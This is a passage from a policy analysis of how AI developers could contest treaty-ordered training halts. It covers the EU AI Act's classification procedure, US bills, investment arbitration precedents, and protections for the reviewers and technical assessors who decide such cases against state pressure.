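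The exceptions to immunity are narrow. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that organisations whose immunity rests on a 1945 American statute have no more protection than foreign governments, which claimants can sue over commercial activities. A landlord could sue some agencies over unpaid rent, for example. But a trigger finding is an official act rather than a commercial one, and a well-drafted AI treaty would grant the agency fuller immunity.

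When European courts decide whether an international organization is immune from suit, they consider whether the claimant has another remedy. In a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights treated the availability of a reasonable alternative as an important factor in accepting the agency's immunity. The Srebrenica ruling weakened this factor, since the relatives had no alternative and still lost. Even so, European courts would be more likely to uphold an AI agency's immunity if developers could bring their own cases before the treaty's review body.

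### Contesting a classification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a detailed procedure for classifying a model as risky and letting its developer object, but it is an imperfect comparison because the law does not halt training. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it covers only models placed on the EU market, not those still in research or development.

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 52 sets out the procedure that follows, and developers' right to go to court comes from the EU's general treaty rules.

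| Step | Who acts | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Report that the model meets the condition | Developer | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will |
| Argue that the model is an exception | Developer | With that report |
| Accept or reject the arguments | Commission | No deadline |
| Designate a model on other criteria | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | No deadline |
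| Ask for reassessment of a designation | Developer | Six months after the designation at the earliest |
| Ask the General Court to annul the decision | Developer | Within two months and ten days of receiving it |

The developer bears the burden of proving that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the developer's arguments are insufficient, the classification stands.

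As the article is worded, reassessment is available only for models that the Commission has designated, so a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments failed cannot use it. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A developer that has removed a dangerous ability could meet that condition, but one that says the Commission misread the original tests probably could not and would have to go to court within the two-month deadline.

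Designation also depends on criteria other than test scores, such as the number of registered business users. According to a European Commission Q&A page, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer could therefore win an argument about thirteen disputed passes and still lose the case because its model works for long periods without supervision.

Article 52 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows no changes to it from the Digital Omnibus, that year's package of amendments. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is the closest thing in EU law to an order to halt.

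A court victory may come too late, as Meta found with Facebook Marketplace, and damages are hard to win. In 2013 the European Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017 because the Commission had changed its economic model without showing UPS the final version, but FedEx had bought TNT by then. UPS sought about €1.7 billion in damages, and the court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not shown that the mistake caused its losses. A developer that was not shown a laboratory's final scoring method could face the same obstacle, because it would have to prove that seeing the method would have changed the result.

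### Three American bills

In the United States, a trigger finding might have no domestic legal force. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas because Congress had not passed a law to give it effect. Unless an AI treaty were written to apply directly, Congress would need to pass such a law before the government could enforce a halt, and that law could specify what a developer may contest.

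Congress is considering bills that would let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed review procedure of these. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order if a model appears to present an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent for that.

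The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. These terms are generous to the developer, but the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary has to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes a new finding on the current facts. The developer can ask a federal court in Washington, D.C. to review the evidence only after the Secretary issues the final order. The court must set a timetable within ten days of the filing, but the text sets no deadline for a ruling, and filing does not lift the order. A developer might wait six weeks before any judge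 could consider its objections, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional.

The judge could cancel the final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would probably cancel it if the Secretary had ignored logs showing that testers gave the model hints, but would probably uphold it if the Secretary had read the logs and explained why the hints made no difference, even if the judge disagreed. In either case, nobody independent of the department would decide the score afresh.

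Another clause could make an AI treaty harder to enforce, because it makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such restriction would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it. The clause responds to release limits based on unspecified criteria, which ARI criticised in August. A score of 112 out of 200 does not by itself show that a catastrophe is imminent, so a President who enforced a treaty halt because of such a score would have to either make that extra finding or rely on a later law that expressly mentions this section.

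Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that text with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Two recent proposals would let the government block the release of an AI model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so the government could stop a release by not approving it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The sponsors' press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises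 "due process" and a "targeted emergency authority" but does not explain what a developer could do about an order.

Unless Congress rules it out, general American law lets a company ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision, or to make the agency act if it has delayed unreasonably. The right to challenge delay would matter most under a licensing law, where an unanswered application has the same effect as a refusal. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If the safety standards were among the delayed parts, the first developer to contest an order would have no standards to measure its model against.

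Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would involve a judge from the start. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat on the same scale. Court delays would hurt the government under this rule, whereas they hurt the developer under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Training could continue until the judge ruled, as it can during an appeal that suspends a halt.

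Developers could also seek compensation under the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A claim over a short halt would be weak. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh several factors, including how much the landowners lost and what they could reasonably have expected.

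### Suing under an investment treaty

Foreign companies can sometimes also take the host government to arbitration. Governments have signed more than 2,500 treaties that protect each other's investors, and most let an investor bring a claim without asking its own government for help. Usually three arbitrators hear the case, and if the investor wins, the host government has to pay damages.

Few of today's leading developers could use investment arbitration against the government that matters most to them. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so they are not foreign investors in the United States, and the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. A claim is more likely from an American company training a model in South Korea, or a Chinese one training in Germany. Companies can route an investment through a third country to gain treaty protection, but they have to do it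 before a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015 arbitrators dismissed a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Australia because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary too late.

Four other cases come closer to an AI halt, since each began with a government restricting a product or technology that it considered dangerous.

| Case | What the government did | Claim | Outcome |
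|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall v Germany | Closed nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 | About €4.7 billion | Settled in 2021, with €1.425 billion for Vattenfall |
| Chemtura v Canada | Ended approval of the pesticide lindane in 2002 | About $80 million | Claims rejected in 2010 |
| Philip Morris v Uruguay | Required larger health warnings and only one variant per cigarette brand, 2008–09 | About $22 million | Claims rejected in 2016, and the company paid $7 million towards Uruguay's costs |
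| Huawei v Sweden | Barred Huawei's equipment from 5G mobile networks in 2020 | 5.2 billion kronor at first, over $500 million | Still undecided in early 2025 |

Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, received the most money, but the arbitrators never ruled on whether Germany had acted unlawfully. Germany had extended the life of its reactors in 2010 and reversed itself a few months later. The company challenged the reversal in both Germany's Constitutional Court and arbitration. In 2016 the court upheld most of the nuclear phase-out but required compensation for some of the electricity the companies could no longer sell and for money they had spent because of the extension. In 2020 it found that parliament had still not fixed this, and the settlement followed within months. The domestic ruling is the more likely cause of the settlement, though the arbitration may have added pressure.

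### Was the halt unlawful, or only mistaken?

A developer's first argument would be *expropriation*. A government has to compensate an investor if it takes the investor's property or if its rules destroy nearly all of the property's value. Chemtura lost its expropriation claim partly because lindane made up a small share of its Canadian sales. A developer under a 30-day halt would have the same difficulty because it keeps its chips, its other models and the paused weights. If the government ordered it to delete the weights, the claim would be far stronger.

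*Fair and equitable treatment* is a better basis for a claim. Most investment treaties require it, and arbitrators read it as protecting investors from arbitrary or grossly unfair conduct, and sometimes from breaches of specific assurances. A government might violate it by enforcing a halt while refusing to show the developer any evidence, or by continuing to enforce the halt after the review body had lifted it.

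The government would answer that it was using its *police powers*, its ordinary authority to protect the public. Under this doctrine, a state owes no compensation for a measure that is in good faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate, even if it costs investors a great deal. Both Canada and Uruguay won on this ground. The Philip Morris tribunal asked whether the rules were reasonable when Uruguay adopted them, and did not require proof that they had reduced smoking. By that test, a halt does not become unlawful when a retest lowers the score from 112 to 99. The developer has to show that the government acted badly given what it knew at the time.

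Acting on international advice helped both Canada and Uruguay. Canada had committed to reviewing lindane under an international agreement on pollutants, and the arbitrators counted that as evidence of good faith, although Chemtura said the real motive was to protect trade with the United States. A Canadian board of review had criticised parts of the regulator's work while accepting its conclusion as scientifically reasonable, and the arbitrators declined to redo the science. Uruguay, a small country, could rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and the research behind it. A government enforcing a trigger finding could likewise point to the agency's tests, provided it could show the arbitrators how the laboratory got the score.

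International backing does not always protect a government, however. Romania withdrew tax breaks from investors in 2005 to meet the EU's rules for joining. In 2013 arbitrators ordered it to pay two of those investors, the Swedish Micula brothers, about £70 million plus interest for withdrawing them. The European Commission then told Romania that paying would break EU law. A state could face the same conflict if an AI treaty required it to halt a developer's work and an investment treaty required it to compensate the developer.

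*Security exceptions* give governments a further defence, but their wording varies widely, and some treaties have none. Others protect measures necessary for security and let arbitrators decide whether a measure was necessary. In a case about satellite spectrum that India took back from investors in 2011, the arbitrators accepted the security argument for the 60 per cent they thought the military needed and found that India owed compensation for the rest. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes furthest, because the tribunal must find that the exception applies if either government invokes it. An American developer halted in South Korea would therefore probably lose once Seoul invoked it.

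Huawei's case is the best test of a discrimination claim. Sweden's telecoms regulator named Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, after consulting the armed forces and the security service, and Swedish courts upheld the ban. Arbitrators cannot easily check an intelligence assessment of what a company might do. A model's test score gives them more to examine, which should help a government that halts every model above the trigger and hurt one that halts only Chinese models.

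### Careful testers or timid governments

The case for allowing these claims is that someone should compensate developers for careless findings. The agency is immune and the review body can only lift the halt, so without damages, member governments pay nothing when a laboratory botches a test. If they had to pay, they would press the agency to keep proper logs and repeat doubtful tests. The prospect of compensation might also make states with large AI companies more willing to join, since a treaty that can wrongly stop a project worth billions is easier to defend at home if developers are paid for such mistakes.

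But the threat of a claim can deter a government even when it is in the right. In 2013, New Zealand decided to wait for the legal challenges to Australia's plain cigarette packaging before adopting similar rules. It passed its law only in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost its case against Australia. Uruguay considered softening its rules after Philip Morris sued, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for its defence. Even a claim that fails can therefore delay a policy, particularly in a country whose annual budget is smaller than the company's revenue.

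Governments also face more legal risk from enforcing a needless halt than from ignoring a correct finding, because a developer can sue over the halt, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no investment treaty to sue under. A developer that loses $10 million a day could claim $900 million for a needless 90-day halt. A small state hosting a foreign data centre would therefore have a strong reason to look for faults in a finding before cutting the power.

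Arbitration also gives the agency's laboratory little incentive to be careful. Arbitrators ask whether the government behaved reasonably, so a careful government can defeat a claim even when the laboratory was careless. The laboratory's members would bear the cost of an award only if the treaty required them to.

Whichever side is right about deterrence, damages are a poor remedy for the developer. Chemtura waited eight years for a ruling after Canada ended its approvals, and Vattenfall received its money ten years after its reactors closed. Investment tribunals can recommend temporary measures but rarely try to suspend a safety rule, and most awards consist only of money. A payment in the 2030s would not restore a developer's lost seven-month lead over its rivals.

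### Barring, capping or replacing the claims

Negotiators can exclude a subject from investment arbitration by naming it. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, lets its members deny investors any claim over tobacco controls. An AI treaty could do the same for measures that carry out a trigger finding. This exclusion should end when the review body lifts the halt, so that investors could sue a government that kept enforcing it.

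An AI treaty that barred investment claims would have to override older investment treaties, and it could do so only between states that had joined it. If China stayed out, a Chinese company could still bring a claim against Germany under the investment treaty between the two countries. Cancelling older treaties would be slow, since many protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after they end. The AI treaty should therefore list the investment treaties it changes, and its members should write the same exclusion into new investment treaties.

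Some states will think a complete bar unfair, and European courts may agree, since the right to property covers companies too. As a compromise, a cap could limit compensation to costs the developer can document, such as idle chips and staff, and exclude the profits it expected from the unfinished model, which are the largest and most speculative part of any claim. Payment could be based on the audited figures that developers would file before any finding to help set the threshold for interim relief.

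A compensation fund would replace lawsuits. When the review body cancelled a finding, the fund would pay the developer's documented costs within a few weeks, regardless of fault. Britain did something similar during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, when it paid farmers more than £1 billion for slaughtered animals, including healthy ones killed as a precaution. Expecting payment gives farmers less reason to hide sick animals, and it would give developers less reason to hide models that might be halted by mistake.

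Developers could finance the fund, as oil importers finance the international funds that pay for tanker spills. If the agency ordered one 30-day halt a year, at a cost of $10 million a day, and one halt in ten was mistaken, the fund would pay an average of $30 million a year, which ten developers could cover with $3 million each. But a single mistaken halt would cost $300 million at once, equal to ten years of contributions, so the member states would have to lend the fund enough to cover the first claim.

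Compensating developers without proof of fault removes the pressure on laboratories to be careful, but the treaty can restore some of it. If the review body found that a laboratory had broken its own protocol, the agency could pay the first tenth of the compensation, $30 million in this example, from its own budget. A developer that had withheld logs or hidden a more capable version of its model would get nothing. Neither would a developer whose halt ended because it had fixed the model, since the original finding was correct.

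## Protecting reviewers from the states that appoint them

Governments choose the people who sit on international review bodies, pay them, and sometimes punish them for their rulings. An arbitrator who strikes out the thirteen disputed passes and lifts the halt on an American model might later need China's consent for a second term, and if she upholds the halt, her bank might close her account because of American sanctions. Governments have already used both kinds of pressure against international judges. They have also shut down a regional court and ended two UN monitoring mandates.

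### Second terms at the WTO

Judges on the WTO's Appellate Body could serve a second four-year term if no member government objected. In 2011 the Obama administration refused to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American judge, and she gave up her bid, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR Blocks Hillman's Bid For Second WTO Appellate Body Term*. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *More on Appellate Body Nominations* (2011) quotes the economist Gary Hufbauer complaining that the administration had given no explanation.

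Hillman (2017), in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, cites trade-press reports that U.S. officials wanted someone "more willing to boldly defend U.S. interests". The officials reportedly also thought she had dissented too rarely in cases about anti-dumping duties and similar measures. She had heard only one direct challenge to such an American measure, and the judges had upheld it.

In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea on the WTO Appellate Body and openly gave its reasons, naming four of his cases. Kanth, in *Isolated US still vetoes Chang reappointment to AB*, lists the complaints. The US delegation objected that the judges had written long passages that a dispute between Panama and Argentina did not require, and said the Appellate Body is not an academic body. It made a similar complaint about a case the United States had brought against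 India. In two Chinese challenges to American duties, it accused the judges of making a party's case for it and of reviewing domestic law.

South Korea asked how Washington could blame one judge for decisions that the judges made collectively. It also argued that judges need to know they will not lose their posts for deciding honestly. India asked whether a developing country could now veto any judge whose rulings it considered too harsh on poor countries. Chang lost his seat despite these objections.

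Neither refusal visibly changed the rulings. Thomas Graham, one of the two candidates named in USTR's *U.S. Nominations to the World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body* (2011) after Hillman's rejection, chaired the Appellate Body by 2016. Kanth reported that Graham and his five remaining colleagues wrote to the member governments to protest Chang's treatment. But if a judge quietly softened a paragraph to keep a job, nobody could tell. According to Hillman, sixteen international judges who met in 2007 believed that most of their colleagues did not do this, but still thought the threat to judges' independence, or at least to its appearance, was too great to ignore.

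### Sanctions on a court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) gives its judges a single nine-year term, so no government can threaten to withhold a second one. The United States, which is not a member, has used sanctions instead. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allows sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or citizens of allies such as Israel. By August 2026 his administration had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and a staff lawyer, according to a court statement in the Washington Examiner's *ICC condemns Rubio’s sanctions targeting court president and prosecutor*.

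One of the nine is Kimberly Prost, the first UN Ombudsperson, who had voted to allow an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American troops. She told AP (2025) that she immediately lost her credit cards and that an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. Karim Khan, then the prosecutor, lost his bank accounts, and AP reported that Microsoft cancelled his court email address. The daughters of Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge, can no longer attend work conferences in the United States. Companies that help a sanctioned person risk American fines, so many stop dealing with that person.

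Prost says that the sanctioned officials are undeterred, but others have been less willing to take the risk. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that fear of American retaliation could stop civil society groups from filing briefs, giving evidence and representing victims. An AI review body would also depend on outsiders, because the best evidence of a missed capability may come from an independent evaluator or a developer's employee.

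On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promised to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece" (AFP, 2026, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*). The measures take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies that serve the court. Member states played the sanctions down in public, but several diplomats said privately that the court could clarify its power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). On 7 December the members agreed to form a contact group for talks, but did not adopt the American demands to limit the court's powers (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). So far the sanctions seem to have influenced the court's member governments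 more than its judges.

An AI tribunal would be more exposed to sanctions, because its laboratories would probably run on American chips and software. Sanctions could stop a retest halfway through. The treaty could forbid its members from sanctioning reviewers, but that rule would not bind a state that stayed out or left.

### Closing the whole body

Governments can also act together against a court. The Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, had a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, that individuals could use after trying their own courts. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and dozens of other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized, finding that Zimbabwe had discriminated by race and denied the farmers access to its courts.

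Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported it to the bloc's heads of state. In August 2010 the leaders ordered a review of the tribunal instead of acting against Zimbabwe. The review supported the tribunal's legal authority, but in May 2011 the leaders barred it from taking new cases and refused to renew or replace its judges. In 2012 they decided that any future tribunal would hear only disputes between states. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that President Zuma had acted unlawfully by joining in the suspension, but the ruling did not restore the tribunal.

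Longer terms for the judges would not have prevented the suspension, because every government that could have protected them took part in it or let it happen. A treaty can at least make a suspension slower and more public. It could require a formal amendment, ratified by national parliaments, to suspend the review body, and it could let the judges finish all pending cases.

UN sanctions monitors were easier to remove, because their mandates expire unless the Security Council renews them. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed a month later, after it had begun to examine reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons.

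The panel on Iran came back when the UN reimposed sanctions in September 2025, but it never started work because the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint its experts. A year later Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate, with 11 members in favour and two abstaining (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Both countries argue that the 2015 nuclear deal had ended the UN sanctions and that the panel therefore had nothing to monitor.

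Other governments have sometimes rebuilt such bodies in settings where no state has a veto. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. The following June, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the attackers. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a team to monitor sanctions on North Korea. The team can publish reports, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia can dismiss it as a group of its opponents.

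An AI review body should have no expiry date, so that a state would need a majority to close it and could not do so by withholding consent.

### A reviewer on short contracts

The UN Ombudsperson faces a less visible form of pressure: insecure employment. In *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum, following Secretariat Briefing*, delivered to the sanctions committee on 30 November 2023, Malanjum (2023) said the UN classed him as a consultant. He had a fixed term on paper, but in practice he worked under a series of contracts of varying length, with no guarantee of the next one.

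UN guidelines put consultants under the "overall management" of a department, in his case the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs. The department was supposed to give him "substantive advice" and evaluate his performance when it considered keeping him on. His two assistants worked for the department, and he had no managerial authority over them. The office had its own budget from 2019, but the department still had to approve his travel. He had to travel to interview petitioners, but he had no UN travel document, and some states do not recognise UN immunity without one.

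Malanjum stressed that nobody had ever approached him about how to decide a case, and that the department had not blocked any travel. He was concerned that this depended on the goodwill of the officials in charge at the time. A later official could end the informal arrangements without breaking any rule.

*Compendium*, a 2015 review of UN sanctions, found that the Ombudsperson's contract and staffing did not meet the office's need for independence, and recommended that the term of appointment match the office's mandate. Eight years later, Malanjum was still asking for this kind of security. The Security Council renewed the office's mandate in June 2024, but a longer mandate does not by itself give the Ombudsperson a longer contract. This kind of dependence can slow a review even when nobody intends harm, as it did when the UN could not pay for the interview trip.

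The treaty that creates an AI ombudsperson should set the length of the appointment, the salary and the number of staff, and give the ombudsperson the power to hire those staff. Any change to these terms should apply only to the next ombudsperson.

### What happened to each safeguard

*A single long term* removes the threat that Chang faced. Hillman recommends it, and Brazil proposed six or seven years at the 2016 meeting. The ICC's experience suggests that a government may then turn to worse forms of pressure. A judge who leaves office in her fifties may also want another job from her government, so the treaty should provide a pension or a salary for some years afterwards.

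*Appointment by a committee* has a fairly good record in the EU. A panel made up mainly of former EU judges and senior national judges reviews candidates for the EU courts. It has advised against several, including sitting judges who wanted another term, and governments have in practice followed its advice. Committees work less well between hostile states, which would argue about who sits on them. The tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in The Hague in 1981 has three members from each side and three from other countries. If the two sides cannot agree on the neutral members, an outside appointing authority chooses them. The tribunal has heard thousands of claims between two governments that have no diplomatic relations, which makes it a useful model for Washington and Beijing.

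*Drawing reviewers by lot* makes it harder to arrange a friendly panel. The Appellate Body assigned judges to cases partly at random, and the USMCA's rapid response panels are also drawn by lot. But a lottery doesn't protect reviewers after they rule, as Chang's case shows.

Unsigned rulings failed to protect judges at the WTO. Washington still singled out Chang because it knew which three judges had heard each appeal. Hillman would let judges publish anonymous dissents, but notes that governments can easily guess the author when only three judges hear a case. A larger panel would make the author harder to identify.

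Under the Appellate Body's own procedures, judges whose terms had ended could complete appeals they had already begun. This allowed the body to rule on Australia's plain cigarette packaging in June 2020, six months after it had lost its quorum. The United States had objected to the practice since 2017 and used it as a reason to block new appointments. USTR (2019) argued that a document completed partly by a former member was not an Appellate Body report. An AI treaty should put the rule in its own text, so that no one can claim the judges invented it.

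*Advance funding* has been tried only on a small scale. In 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until members agreed to sharply cut spending on the Appellate Body. The ICC, expecting sanctions, paid its staff in advance for the rest of 2025. Advance funding can keep a body running for a time, but not if no bank will hold the money. An AI review body should hold at least two years' budget in several currencies, at banks in more than one country.

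*Immunity and a friendly host state* protect reviewers from arrest and lawsuits where they work. The Netherlands hosts the ICC and supports it, but Dutch law cannot make an American company serve a judge. Location still matters, because the court's members moved their 2026 annual meeting from New York to The Hague when American sanctions and visa restrictions would have limited attendance, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). DW reported that the court has also replaced Microsoft Office with German open-source software. An AI review body should be based outside both leading AI powers and own the machines it uses to retest models.

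*Blocking laws* forbid companies from obeying foreign sanctions. The EU has had one since 1996, but Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) notes that member states have rarely applied it and have interpreted it differently. In 2018 the EU extended it to new American sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market more than paying a European fine. The EU had not used the law for the ICC by November 2026, when its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026)). Reboul (2026) argues in *The Clock Is Ticking* that the European Commission should activate it before the licence delaying the American measures expires. A blocking law would probably help more if governments also promised to compensate companies for American penalties.

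Judges can also sue, as three ICC judges did in an American court in June 2026 to overturn their sanctions (The Express Tribune, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports a separate suit by four organisations in August. The judges' case was still pending when the United States sanctioned the whole court.

### The case for renewal

Washington's position at the WTO had some basis in the rules. Governments had written that a judge "may" be reappointed, which implies that they may also decline. The judges conceded in their letter that "there is no right of reappointment" (Coalition for Prosperous America, *Improving the Functioning of the World Trade Organization*, 2016). According to *United States Blocks Reappointment of WTO Appellate Body Member* (2016), the United States opposed single terms because they would prevent governments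 from removing judges who did the job badly. Japan had no objection to Chang, the judge whose reappointment the United States blocked, but agreed that reappointment was not automatic and thought the real dispute was about what checks should apply to the judges.

This argument is stronger for AI than for trade. A reviewer who keeps misreading test logs could allow a dangerous model to be released, and states would not accept such a reviewer for nine years. But a veto over renewal is a poor remedy for incompetence, because the government using it is often a party to the cases and can punish a correct ruling as easily as a careless one. Hillman argues that judges are safer when they answer to many states in roughly equal measure. By that reasoning, renewal by a two-thirds vote would be less harmful than renewal by consensus, although a large bloc could still abuse it.

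An ICC judge can be removed only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only if two-thirds of the other judges recommend it and two-thirds of the member states then agree. States that dislike a ruling need a different remedy, such as the binding interpretations that Hillman wants WTO members to use. Brazil also suggested a regular meeting at which governments could criticise the judges' approach without any judge's job depending on it. Together these would give states much of the control they can reasonably ask for, though they would not satisfy a government that wants to control the result of a particular case.

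### Assessors with something to lose

Most people who could serve as technical assessors in an AI case work for AI developers or governments, or for non-profit groups that those companies and governments fund. An independent evaluator may also depend on companies for access to their models. If its staff helped uphold a halt, the affected company could refuse the evaluator access the following year.

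Suppose the world has 60 qualified assessors, of whom 40 work for developers, 12 for governments and eight for neither. Excluding everyone with a tie to a developer or government leaves eight. If each side can then reject three, two remain for a panel that needs three. The exclusion rules should therefore depend on how directly an assessor could gain from the case.

| Tie | Rule |
|---|---|
| Current job with any developer | No service as an assessor, though the parties may call the person as a witness |
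| Job with, or payment from, the developer or its competitors in the past three years | Excluded from that case |
| Shares or share options in an AI company | Sell them before joining the list, or stay off it |
| Employer receives more than a tenth of its income from a party | Excluded from that case |
| Job with a government | Excluded if that government is the home state or the challenger, and on paid leave during any other case |
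| Job offer from a party | Disclose it at once, and accept no post with a party for two years after the ruling |
| Helped to write the test, or works for the laboratory that ran it | Excluded from that case |
| Public statements about the developer or its country | Disclose before joining the list, and the arbitrators decide whether they suggest bias |

The three years and the tenth are guesses, and states would have to adjust them after seeing who was left. The authority could also enlarge the pool by employing assessors on ten-year contracts. Thirty people at $1 million a year each would cost $30 million a year, the same as three days of needless halt at the $10 million a day assumed earlier. Generous pay would help them ignore offers from developers.

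Disclosure will not catch someone a government secretly pays or threatens. Suppose a government controls six of the 30 people on the list. If the arbitrators draw three assessors by lot, the panel will include at least one of the six about half the time, and a majority of it will come from the six about 9 per cent of the time. With five assessors, the chance of a majority falls to about 4 per cent. The assessors should answer the same questions in writing before they talk to one another, so that one person's odd answers stand out.

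The reviewers' names could stay secret during the case. States and developers would object to people when they join the list, and the arbitrators would check for ties to the particular dispute. The arbitrators would reveal the five names with the ruling on day 30, and the developer could still object until day 37, when the power to reopen the case would end. This would prevent threats during the case but not sanctions afterwards.

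Assessors, unlike judges, can also prove their competence by taking a test. Each year the authority could send them old test transcripts, some with hints planted by its staff, and ask them to find the hints. Assessors who repeatedly missed them would be removed from the list. This would give governments the check on performance that they wanted from renewal, without letting anyone dismiss an assessor over the answer in a real case. It would work only for questions with a known answer. The arbitrators would still have to decide matters of judgment, such as whether 300 attempts are too many.
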